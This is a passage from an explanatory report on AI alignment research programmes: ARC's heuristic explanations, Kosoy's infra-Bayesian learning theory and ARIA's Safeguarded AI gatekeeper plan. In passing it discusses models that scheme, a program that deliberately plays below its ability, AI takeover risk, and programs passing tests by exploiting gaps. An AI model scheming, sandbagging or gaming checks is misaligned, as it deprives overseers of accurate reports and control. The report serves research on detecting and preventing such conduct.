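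Anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to ARC's original goal, is mostly on hold. Winer couldn't say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

### Criticism from inside and outside

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that its plan would work. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) argues that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack" because that is how people write. An explanation of the model therefore has to assume some facts. But if it can assume that one, it might also assume that the model always behaves well when asked to, which is what the explanation is supposed to examine.

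Matolcsi also worried about what an explanation of limited size would include. In ordinary training, a model learns whatever improves its performance. An explanation would have to account for any scheming by the model, even if the scheming had no effect on performance, while ignoring many other details that don't affect performance either. He saw no way to define a score that would reward this.

An ARC researcher first replied that the best case for the agenda was a more limited aim, to develop a theory of heuristic arguments far enough to apply it to neural networks. After more thought and discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with facts that come from data. ARC still wanted to work mainly on explanations, because it expected the problem of handling such facts to become clearer once it had some explanations.

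Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, after his return. In 2025 ARC thought it might treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as given. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much losing its queen reduces a program's chance of winning. Only facts about the data count as given, and simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack" are preferable to ones such as "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. He also thinks dividing effort is no longer a worry, because the explanation now covers the model's structure in general and the estimator handles the remaining details by using more computing time.

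This is a better answer to Matolcsi than ARC had in 2025, and it makes the plan easier to prove wrong. But Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the plan more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier step, which is explaining a trained network completely. ARC has not yet done that for any interesting case. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to judge.

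Matolcsi's account of his time at ARC may matter more for the talent claim. He had volunteered to explain the agenda to the public, and ARC supported him. More than a year later, he still couldn't describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best. He thought ARC had a very smart team and might well discover a useful technique by accident. If someone on that team couldn't work out the plan by asking the people who devised it, new recruits would have struggled too, however good they were at mathematics.

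One commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected more broadly that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the situation, so no analysis of the weights can determine whether the model is doing what people want. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano illustrated his approach with a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. ARC's estimator would give the program a lower probability of winning in those games, though it would never report that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, a developer could use the estimator to get the probability that people investigating an incident would find something that looked horribly wrong.

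That works only for harm that an investigation would uncover. Christiano accepts this and says ARC would eventually have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just to the observations. He has some ideas for doing so but calls them far from complete.

Another commenter pointed out that a compact explanation of how a model succeeds could help developers build more capable models. The danger seems real, since Wu and colleagues themselves hope to make training much more efficient where rare events dominate the error.

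### Christiano's odds

Christiano announced his return to ARC by early August 2026 and planned to spend the next six months mainly on its research. His 10% estimate is for an outcome that would require ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. ARC would have to do this before AI systems much more capable than people made its work obsolete.

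He believes that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but he expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower the total risk only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A project with a 10% chance of removing a 20% risk entirely would lower it by two percentage points. The reduction he expects is a fifth of that, because success would leave some risk and others might have solved the problem anyway. He still considers this exceptional value for such a small organisation. These figures are his personal judgements, made just after he chose to lead the project.

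His prediction about failure is easier to check. He thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, roughly between February and August 2027. MIRI's theory programme ran for about a decade without such a test. An early failure would at least free ARC's researchers for other work.

By mid-November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's blog still listed nothing newer than Winer's overview. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano put the chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the US government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. He also said no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If AI advances that fast, ARC could run out of time even if its approach is right.

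### ARC's record so far

Outside experts have shown some respect for ARC's work. A leading machine learning conference accepted Hilton's paper on rare outputs from language models. John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have published research on Neyman's precise version of the no-coincidence principle. AISI helped pay for the 2026 paper. No funder seems to have published a review of ARC's theory as thorough as Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, so it is hard to say whether experts would rate ARC's best paper above logical induction.

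ARC has not got far towards its original goal. It hasn't solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and is doing little direct work on it. It has met its 2025 goal for wide, shallow random networks, which is a real achievement, but that goal was much easier than the original one. Since the estimators don't yet work on trained networks in general, they can't have changed how a developer trains or tests one.

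The timing of ARC's progress counts against a simple version of the claim that talent was the bottleneck. ARC had researchers with doctorates in theoretical computer science and mathematics from early on, but says its work sped up only when it adopted a more precise goal. Christiano's return can't have caused the speed-up, because he came back a year later. We would expect roughly this pattern if badly posed problems had been the bottleneck.

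The evidence is hard to interpret because new people were also contributing at about the same time. The 2026 paper has four joint first authors, including Wilson Wu, who had an American fellowship for graduate students, and Winer, the postdoctoral physicist. Wu and Winer may have been unusually good, but it is also likely that early-career researchers could contribute so much because ARC now had a question they could test on a computer. People with a strong mathematical background had come up with that question, so talent may have helped ARC most by improving its choice of problem.

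## How far has the learning-theoretic agenda got?

Vanessa Kosoy studies whole classes of learning agents, whereas ARC studies particular networks. She and her colleagues at CORAL have proved results that specialists in learning theory respect, but these concern agents far simpler than any that would be hard to control.

### Agents smaller than their world

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list of hypotheses about its environment, and adjusts the probabilities as it makes observations. The standard proofs that it will learn to predict well assume realizability, which means that a true description of the environment is on the list and has a probability above zero. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses coin tosses to illustrate what can happen when this assumption fails.

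Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the coin lands in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After these 15 tosses, ten of them tails, the agent gives another tail a probability of 11/17, or about 65%. The next 16 tosses are all heads. The agent favours tails for the first five of them, and in the following run it favours the wrong side for 11 tosses. More data doesn't help, because all of the agent's hypotheses assume a fixed bias and none describes these runs.

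Gelb argues that any agent in the physical world is in this position. An exact model of the world would need far more computation than the agent can perform, partly because the world contains the agent. Two agents also can't both have perfect models of each other, since each would then have a perfect model of itself.

One reader objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it couldn't simulate. Suppose a hidden rule assigns each network of points either the size of its largest group of points that all connect to each other or the size of its largest group with no connections between them. Both are very slow to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell them apart by asking about ten points that all connect to each other, because the answer is 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied that this was true but that such cases were contrived, and that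 it was extremely implausible that people could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that also included an exact description of the universe. This is convincing for an agent that acts in the physical world, though an agent that only solves sudokus wouldn't have the problem.

### Planning for the worst case

In 2020 Appel and Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might cover how a car responds to its pedals but not what the driver will do. For each action x, a hypothesis h gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, h(x). The agent values the action by the average reward under the least favourable distribution in the set,

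v(x) = min over P in h(x) of the average reward from x under P,

and takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose one option pays $1 with probability 0.5, and another pays $1 with a probability that the agent knows only to be between 0.4 and 0.9. The agent compares the worst cases, which are worth $0.50 and $0.40, and takes the first option. Over 1,000 rounds it can expect $500. That is $400 less than the second option would be expected to pay if its probability were 0.9, and $100 more than if it were 0.4. A Bayesian who considered every probability in the range equally likely would value the second option at $0.65 and choose it, which looks like the better choice with stakes like these.

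Worst-case planning makes more sense against an opponent who can exploit predictable mistakes. In Gelb's example, a predictor called Omega will ask a Bayesian, Bob, one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob can bet $1 on his answer and wins $1.10 if he is right, so he expects to gain five cents a round. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475). An infra-Bayesian's hypothesis allows for every way Omega might choose the question, including this one, so she doesn't bet.

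Economists and statisticians had studied worst-case planning over sets of probabilities long before 2020. Infra-Bayesianism adds a rule for updating these sets. An agent that recalculated the worst case from scratch after each observation might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. The rule therefore records how well the plan would have done in the possibilities the observation ruled out, and the agent takes this into account when it looks for the worst case.

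Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two options. In risky worlds, the option that usually gave the higher reward also carried a chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially put the figure at 1% typically fell about 610 points short of the best possible policy, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent started with the correct probability, it fell only 0.4 points short, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Caution therefore improved results when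 the Bayesian agent's probabilities were badly wrong, but worsened them when those probabilities were right and most worlds were safe.

### What counts as regret

Let V* be the highest worst-case value that any action has under the true hypothesis. An agent's regret over T rounds is

regret = T × V* − average total reward.

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. If regret over T rounds grows only as fast as √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For instance, if regret equals √T, the average shortfall is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

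This standard compares the agent with what it could have guaranteed, not with the best it could have done in hindsight. In the example with two options, V* is 0.5, so an agent that always takes the first option has no regret, even if the second would have given a reward 90% of the time. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses this lenient standard because no agent can meet the usual one in some of the environments it covers.

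The standard gets stricter as the agent considers more hypotheses. Suppose it also considers the hypotheses that the second option pays with probability at least 0.6, 0.7, and so on up to 0.9. If the option pays 90% of the time, all of these are true, and low regret under the last one requires the agent to earn nearly 90 cents a round. A worst-case planner can therefore learn to take a good risk if its designers included a hypothesis under which the risk is good.

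### Two papers at a leading conference

The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading conference in the field, accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper in 2025. In their setting, the environment can draw its response to each action from any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and it can change the distribution every round in reaction to the agent's past actions. Appel and Kosoy asked which sets of hypotheses let an agent keep its regret over T rounds below some power of T smaller than T, such as √T.

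Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent risks from hypotheses that its observations can't distinguish, to within a margin ε, from its present beliefs. Such a learner exists if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate the environment well enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no such learner exists. For a class of problems with finitely many situations and actions, they reduced the growth of the best known bound from T^(2/3) to √T. Their upper and lower bounds still don't match in general, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

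Their learner forms its beliefs through a prediction market like the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which bets against the market when the odds conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit reliably and end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the total conflict has to stay small.

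However, the market's odds can fit the true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, odds of 90% fit the hypothesis that an option pays at least 70% of the time, but they are too high if it actually pays 80% of the time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

Kosoy was encouraged that two theories which grew out of the same questions about unproven mathematics fit together in this way. This fit is good evidence that MIRI's best result was useful to later theorists, but weaker evidence that either theory will help with alignment, since the new learner deals with ordinary outcomes and rewards, and Appel and Kosoy cite two other works as inspiration for the market.

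COLT accepted a second paper in 2026, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which studies prediction rather than action. In each round, the learner sees a situation and predicts a set of possible outcomes. The prediction is correct if the set includes what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. An app that suggests emojis, for example, should offer the one the user wants and leave out any that would make no sense in the conversation.

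In the classical theory, where every situation has one right answer, the number of mistakes the best learner may make in N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, ambiguity adds exactly one more growth rate, roughly √N.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that in each of N rounds, one of many numbered lamps shows red or green. One special lamp can only show green, but the learner doesn't know which it is. If the learner predicts "either" for the special lamp, it makes a mistake and never finds out. If it predicts "green" for an ordinary lamp, it makes a mistake when the lamp shows red. A sensible learner predicts "either" the first m times it sees a lamp, then switches to "green" if the lamp has never shown red. It makes at most m mistakes on the special lamp. An adversary can cause one mistake on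 each ordinary lamp, but only after showing that lamp green m times, so the learner makes at most N/m mistakes on ordinary lamps. The total, m + N/m, is smallest when m = √N. With 10,000 rounds, m is 100 and the learner makes at most 200 mistakes. Kosoy's theorems imply that no learner can guarantee fewer than 100 unless it chooses its predictions at random.

Kosoy also showed that the setting covers apple tasting, a known problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only after predicting that it is. Her theorems still assume that the learner's list of hypotheses includes a true one, though an ambiguous hypothesis is easier to get right than an exact one. She reports that her early attempts to drop this assumption suggest that classical methods don't work here.

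Acceptance by COLT shows that specialists thought the results were new and interesting and found no fatal error in the proofs they checked. They may not have checked everything, since Appel and Kosoy's paper runs to 83 pages in the proceedings. Acceptance shows very little about alignment, because a reviewer could have recommended either paper without any opinion about AI risk. The papers' examples include self-driving cars and file compression, and the COLT 2026 *Conference Program* lists Kosoy's talk among others on standard problems in online learning.

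### Can a computer run these learners?

A learner with low regret is useful only if it can choose actions in a reasonable amount of time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found one case in which a computationally efficient learner exists. In this case, the possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, and unknown linear equations link each action to the average outcomes the environment may choose.

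In their simpler algorithm, the learner repeats an action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. Only a few blocks teach it something new about the equations, and each of these may add about n to its regret. In the other blocks, the remaining noise adds about 1/√n per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret over T rounds is n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, total regret is then about 20,000. Their better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence conflicts clearly enough with what the learner believed. This reduces regret to about √T, or a few thousand in the same example, and no algorithm can do much better.

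Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a "small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may need.

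They also disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T when they gave it their notes. A programme might have hired another trained theorist to sharpen a bound on a well-posed problem like this one. The researchers had chosen the problem and proved the weaker bound and most of the hardness results themselves.

### From regret bounds to an alignment protocol

Kosoy and Pathak treat alignment as a learning problem. An AI that serves a group of people must steer events towards outcomes they would like, though it has only partial information about the world, what they want and what other agents will do. If theorists could bound the AI's regret, measured against those people's wishes, developers would have a guarantee that also covered untested situations.

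Kosoy's preferred protocol is Physicalist Superimitation. Roughly, the AI would use its model of the physical world to work out which agent is its user and what that user is trying to achieve, then pursue those aims more capably than the user could.

Much of the theory needed to prove that this protocol works is missing. Kosoy lists three main areas of current work. The first is a theory of how learners exploit the way complicated things are built from simpler parts, which would let them learn from much less data and computation. The second is about agents that reason about their own thinking. The third uses infra-Bayesianism to study several agents learning about each other.

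The second area also includes traps, which are actions with disastrous and irreversible results. If an agent has to press one of two buttons and doesn't know which one is fatal, no learning method can guarantee low regret, because the agent may not survive its first mistake. In the bandit problems above, a bad choice affects only one round. A useful guarantee for a powerful AI would have to deal with traps, perhaps by letting the agent rely on advice or prior knowledge. Theorists would then have to prove that the complete protocol works, and engineers would have to build a system that follows it and is capable enough for people to use instead of the alternatives.

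### A very small group

Kosoy appealed unsuccessfully for a small sum to hire a third researcher at CORAL, enough to cover about a year's salary and employment costs and some travel to conferences. Five funders, including ARIA, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported the previous year's work, though some of that money went to Kosoy personally rather than to CORAL.

Vinayak Pathak has since joined CORAL, though not necessarily through that search. *The Thirty Eighth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (PMLR, 2025), which includes Appel and Kosoy's paper, also includes two papers co-written by someone of the same name. If this is the same person, CORAL has recruited an established learning theorist. ARIA and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded Pathak's work with Kosoy.

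Aryal and colleagues worked outside CORAL, in a group of 14 mentees under one mentor at SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. The mentees came from universities in several countries. They produced a working agent, though only for toy problems without continuous states or long sequences of decisions. Newcomers can evidently contribute when they have a concrete task and supervision, but it is much harder to say whether these mentees could have helped to prove the theorems.

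### Objections and replies

Even people who want to understand the agenda find it hard to read. One reader congratulated Appel and Kosoy on their 2025 paper, asked for a gentler explanation, and was told to read the paper, whose main results take up only the first 13 pages. But those pages assume a good deal of mathematics. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part series that includes Gelb's essay, is a more serious attempt to help, and introduces ordinary reinforcement learning before the new theory. MIRI commissioned Gelb's essay, and she finished it at CORAL.

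Critics also think the work is too far from neural networks. In an online discussion, one argued that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would probably be a way of fine-tuning those models to generalise more cautiously. In that case, few of the theorems might carry over. Kosoy answered that she doesn't usually regard making language-model agents safer as a viable route to alignment, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about any approach. She declined to discuss rough practical versions in public because she thinks the information could be dangerous. This may be prudent, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether one is possible.

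Kosoy hopes that her work on learning from simpler parts will explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does, or lead to competitive algorithms with better guarantees. Such an explanation would answer the critics most directly. But the regret bounds published so far are for learners that search through explicit lists or equations, not for networks trained by gradient descent.

Kosoy answers the objection that the agenda is too abstract by arguing that abstract theories can become practical. She compares the theory of agents she wants with information theory, which engineers use to design communication systems. The comparison explains the ambition but doesn't show that a theory of agents will be as useful. Information theory's central quantities, such as channel capacity, apply directly to real equipment, while Kosoy's theory has nothing comparable for today's AI systems.

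The agenda is also slow. Kosoy set it out in 2018, and its final theorems are still a long way off. She doubts that any method could do much to reduce the risk within two years, but thinks it more likely than not that more than 15 years remain. Slow theoretical work makes sense if she is right, but her programme will probably run out of time too if human-level AI arrives as soon as MIRI's researchers expected.

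### What the agenda has achieved

The agenda has won respect from experts. Two papers at COLT within two years would be a good record for a small university group, and they are clearer evidence of outside approval than the mixed reviews MIRI received in 2016. Kosoy and Appel build on established work in learning theory, so their reviewers didn't have to accept an unfamiliar set of problems first.

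Researchers have made limited progress on the agenda's own goals. They now know a good deal about when agents with incomplete hypotheses can learn, and a little about when they can do so efficiently. They have no theorem showing that an alignment protocol works. No AI developer is known to have changed a system because of the agenda, and the only working agents based on it solve toy problems.

Someone who accepted the talent claim would not have predicted such a good technical record from two people who don't count as credentialed theorists. But Kosoy had expert help. She thanks her group leader, Shay Moran, for suggesting that she look into apple tasting and for an idea for handling infinite sets of hypotheses, both of which became part of the 2026 paper. Her experience supports what Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016 about the value of supervision.

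## What did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme get from funding academic mathematicians?

The 22 theory projects that ARIA funded, including Kosoy's, have given Safeguarded AI new ways to describe complicated systems and prove things about them, for about 6% of the programme's budget. But in May 2026 ARIA was still aiming to deliver the common language it wanted from these projects, and it had already cancelled the machine learning work that would have used it.

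### How a gatekeeper would work

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might let society benefit from powerful AI without being harmed by it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI.

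Testing can't rule out failures in untested conditions, including those that arise when users build a model into larger systems. In its original plan, ARIA therefore wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that would hold for every starting condition in an infinite family. It proposed a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed limits. One use ARIA considered was balancing an electricity grid.

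1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters, including the power stations, the lines, the batteries and the way demand varies. People audit the model, because everything else depends on it.
2. They write a safety specification in the same language. It might limit the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing.
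3. Developers train a neural network to control the grid, and another AI searches for a proof that this controller, working in the modelled world, meets the specification. It writes the proof out as a certificate, with enough detail for a simple program to check.
4. The checker accepts or rejects the certificate. Only a controller that passes gets to run the grid. While it runs, other software compares measurements with the model, and a more cautious backup controller is ready to take over.

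The plan relies on certificates being much easier to check than to find. Suppose that under the AI's control a battery gains one unit of energy each minute with probability 3/4 and loses one with probability 1/4, and that the lights go out if it reaches zero. As a certificate, the AI offers a danger score of (1/3)ᵏ when the battery holds k units. The score is 1 when the battery is empty. Its average value a minute later is

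3/4 × (1/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/4 × (1/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/3)ᵏ,

which is the same as its value now. Mathematicians call a quantity whose average never rises a supermartingale, and if it is never negative, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. With ten units in the battery, the chance of a blackout at any time in the future is therefore at most (1/3)¹⁰, or one in 59,049. The AI had to come up with the score, but the checker needs only a line of algebra. Simulations could never establish this, because they always stop after some finite time. Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham, one of the 22, is about supermartingale certificates for more complicated requirements.

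ARIA used "guarantee" more loosely than this example suggests. It was willing to accept estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided the developers also searched for worst cases. Some gatekeepers would therefore have offered good evidence of safety rather than proof.

ARIA also hoped to change what governments and companies thought was possible. It argued that they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees if the research could make it safe to lift this restriction in less than 15 years, and if the restricted systems would meanwhile bring in more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. ARIA put the prevailing view at 30 years and 3%. These numbers came from a simplified model of strategic choices, not from measurements.

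### Where the £59m went

Each of the original Technical Areas was meant to address a different doubt. TA1 would show that people could specify safety in the real world, TA2 that an AI trained to meet such a specification could compete with ordinary AI, and TA3 that organisations would use the specially trained AI.

The mathematicians' share was small. ARIA (2024) offered £3.5m in its first TA1 call, which was for theory. If the 22 projects received all of it, the average grant was about £160,000, roughly half of what Kosoy's small group CORAL spent in the one year it reported. A grant of that size would probably pay for a junior researcher for a year or two, or for part of a professor's time.

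ARIA budgeted much more for building software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice to applicants, lists a total of £14.2m for turning the theory into working software and designing ways for people to use it. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams for 27 to 30 months and to decide after the first year whether each should continue. It also planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to study who should decide what risks are acceptable.

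For TA2, ARIA set aside £18m for a single nonprofit organisation and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The winner would have worked through 2026 and 2027. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams across the UK took part in TA3, two of them led from Oxford. These were small preparatory projects. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

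### What ARIA asked the theorists for

ARIA wanted one document, about as long as a dissertation, that defined languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. This is difficult because specialists already have many such languages, each suited to a different kind of system. An engineer might describe voltage with differential equations, a switch with a list of its possible states, and the weather with probabilities, but a saboteur's actions have no obvious probabilities. A useful model of a power grid may need to include all four, and perhaps link to a model of an epidemic, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity.

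To solve this, ARIA's theorists were to find a common framework in which people could define all the specialist languages and join models written in different ones. Another language for grids wouldn't be enough. Category theory suits this task, and several of the projects use its string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for whatever passes between them. Connecting two boxes describes a larger process, and the mathematics defines how it behaves.

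ARIA compares its greatest ambition here with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL, the standard database language. The comparison shows how much a good choice of language can matter, but also how much depends on other people adopting it, which a funder can't arrange by paying theorists.

ARIA also wanted the framework to cover uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Infra-Bayesianism does this by treating a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, so Kosoy's project was relevant to the programme even though it had little direct connection to power grids.

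ARIA originally planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work. This gave specialists from different fields a reason to cooperate, and gave them feedback that MIRI's small team couldn't have had. But the teams building the software provided a harder test, because theorists can cite one another for years without producing anything an engineer can use.

### Three results and tools

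Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects, released a paper in April 2026 on combining proofs of stability. To prove that a system settles down, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches the state they want. Finding one for a large system is hard. The paper is about how to build one from Lyapunov functions for the system's parts, using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has a guarantee that holds as long as its neighbours' guarantees hold.

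For example, two neighbouring regions of a grid might each correct half of their own deviation from the right frequency every minute but pick up a quarter of the other's. If the deviations are x and y, the next ones are at most x/2 + y/4 and y/2 + x/4, so the total falls to at most three quarters of x + y each minute. Deviations of 20 and 10 become at most 12.5 and 10, which reduces the total from 30 to 22.5. The engineers in one region don't need to know how the other's equipment works, only how much it can disturb their own region. If each region picked up 60% of the other's deviation instead of a quarter, the total could rise to 33, and these limits would no longer guarantee that it falls.

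Another tool is CatColab, software from the Topos Institute in which people build formal models together. It uses category theory to let people connect models of different kinds without translating each one by hand. Myers's ARIA project is at Topos's British branch.

The third is the neural certificate. Nobody could write a danger score like the battery's by hand for a whole power network run by a neural controller. Researchers therefore train another neural network to act as the score, then rigorously check that it has the properties a valid score needs. If it does, it doesn't matter how the network was found. Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate, both leaders of ARIA theory projects, published work on this method with colleagues in 2021. Giacobbe and others presented a related method in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

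It is hard to say how much of this work resulted from ARIA's funding. All of it appears in a reading list of works that ARIA says "motivate, ground, or extend" its thinking, so being listed doesn't mean a grant paid for it. The 2021 paper came out three years before the programme began. Capucci and Myers both held grants before their paper appeared, so it is the most likely to be a result of the programme. The older papers show instead that ARIA recruited people who were already good at what it needed.

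### Why ARIA dropped the machine learning

ARIA cancelled the £18m award in late 2025, when it was about to choose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills TA2 was meant to develop, such as helping people write formal models and find proofs, so funding a dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than at the start.

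Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Few public funders could have acted so fast. Dalrymple gave only the progress of AI as his reason, but his remark about the applicants leaves open whether an outstanding proposal would have made him see the work as more valuable. ARIA hasn't published the proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether a lack of talent played a part.

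ARIA moved the £18m into TA1 and widened it beyond its main focus on tools for controlling physical systems such as grids. The tools would also help people verify software and hardware, audit groups of AI agents and work with less formal knowledge. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a firewall with a proof of its security, to protect internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

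He also thought AI companies might use the tools to train their models. A proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program can pass tests by exploiting gaps in them, while a proof has to cover every case. Such training would directly affect real AI systems, though it would make them better at proving things and wouldn't necessarily change what they try to do. No company is known to have used ARIA's tools this way.

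A few months later ARIA dropped its plan for a second round of TA3 projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the existing teams could finish their work. One reason it gave was that events had disproved its hope that the most dangerous systems might not become openly available. This undermined the original design more than the speed of AI progress alone did, because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI that runs behind it.

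In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), ARIA told Parliament that the change was a way to strengthen the tools that future approaches would need. This is accurate but incomplete, because the demonstration in a physical system had been central to the first plan, and ARIA cancelled the funding round meant to lead to it.

### The second plan

Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann in early 2026, after almost three years as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors normally serve for three years, with a possible extension of two, so the change doesn't seem to have been a response to failure. The term limit is meant to make directors act quickly and stop projects that aren't working. It may suit slow theoretical research less well, because the director who set a problem can leave before the mathematicians solve it. In this case, ARIA kept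 the theorists' contracts and objectives as they were.

In her version of the programme plan, published in May 2026, she no longer expects early international agreement on gatekeepers. She aims instead to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software that people can trust. AI agents now write code much faster than people can check it. ARIA wants the agents to supply proofs as well, so that people need to read only the specification and its assumptions and can leave the rest to a checker.

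Existing proof software was built for people working on fairly small proofs, so ARIA wants a database for AI agents in which adding a statement and checking its proof are the same operation. Many agents could search for proofs at once, and nothing false could get in unless the checker or the basic axioms were wrong. Building it is mostly software engineering, though it relies on the theorists' languages to describe what the database holds.

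The old TA3, since renamed TA2, now accounts for most of the programme's new spending. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA's side, announced £20m for teams that would use AI to prove important software secure in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since committed £22m to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. A separate team will attack the results, which should expose mistakes in the assumptions as well as in the code. ARIA is still accepting proposals, and its funding notice mentions grants of about £2.5–3.5m each, so a single grant could cost as much as all 22 theory projects combined.

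This direction suits ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026. At DARPA, the American defence research agency, she had created a programme that tested formally verified software on real vehicles. But Dalrymple was proposing a verified firewall before she started at ARIA.

In mid-October 2026, ARIA still listed Ammann as programme director. By 23 November, its page still described her appointment but listed no programme director, with no explanation. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

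### A valid proof about the wrong world

Critics of guaranteed safety argue that proofs are the easier part, and that nobody can write a faithful model of the world or say precisely what counts as safe. The battery example illustrates the modelling problem, because its certificate assumed that the battery could go on gaining energy forever. If the battery holds at most ten units, the same controller is certain to empty it eventually, after about 177,000 minutes on average, or roughly four months. The checker would still accept the proof, because every line is correct and it checks the proof only against the model.

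An engineer would spot this omission at once, but others are harder to notice, such as leaving out an unusual fault that trips two power stations together. Nobody has a model of how conversations change people's beliefs that is accurate enough to prove much about an AI that gives advice. The specification is also difficult, because it isn't obvious how to write a formula for harm that covers both an electric shock and a slow loss of control over an institution.

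ARIA made answering this objection the purpose of TA1. Part of its answer is that AI assistants can extract the models from data and scientific papers, and experts can then correct them. ARIA also planned to start with systems that scientists understand well and can measure in detail, where the main difficulty is how many parts the systems have. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, but success with a grid would be weak evidence about the cases that worry critics most.

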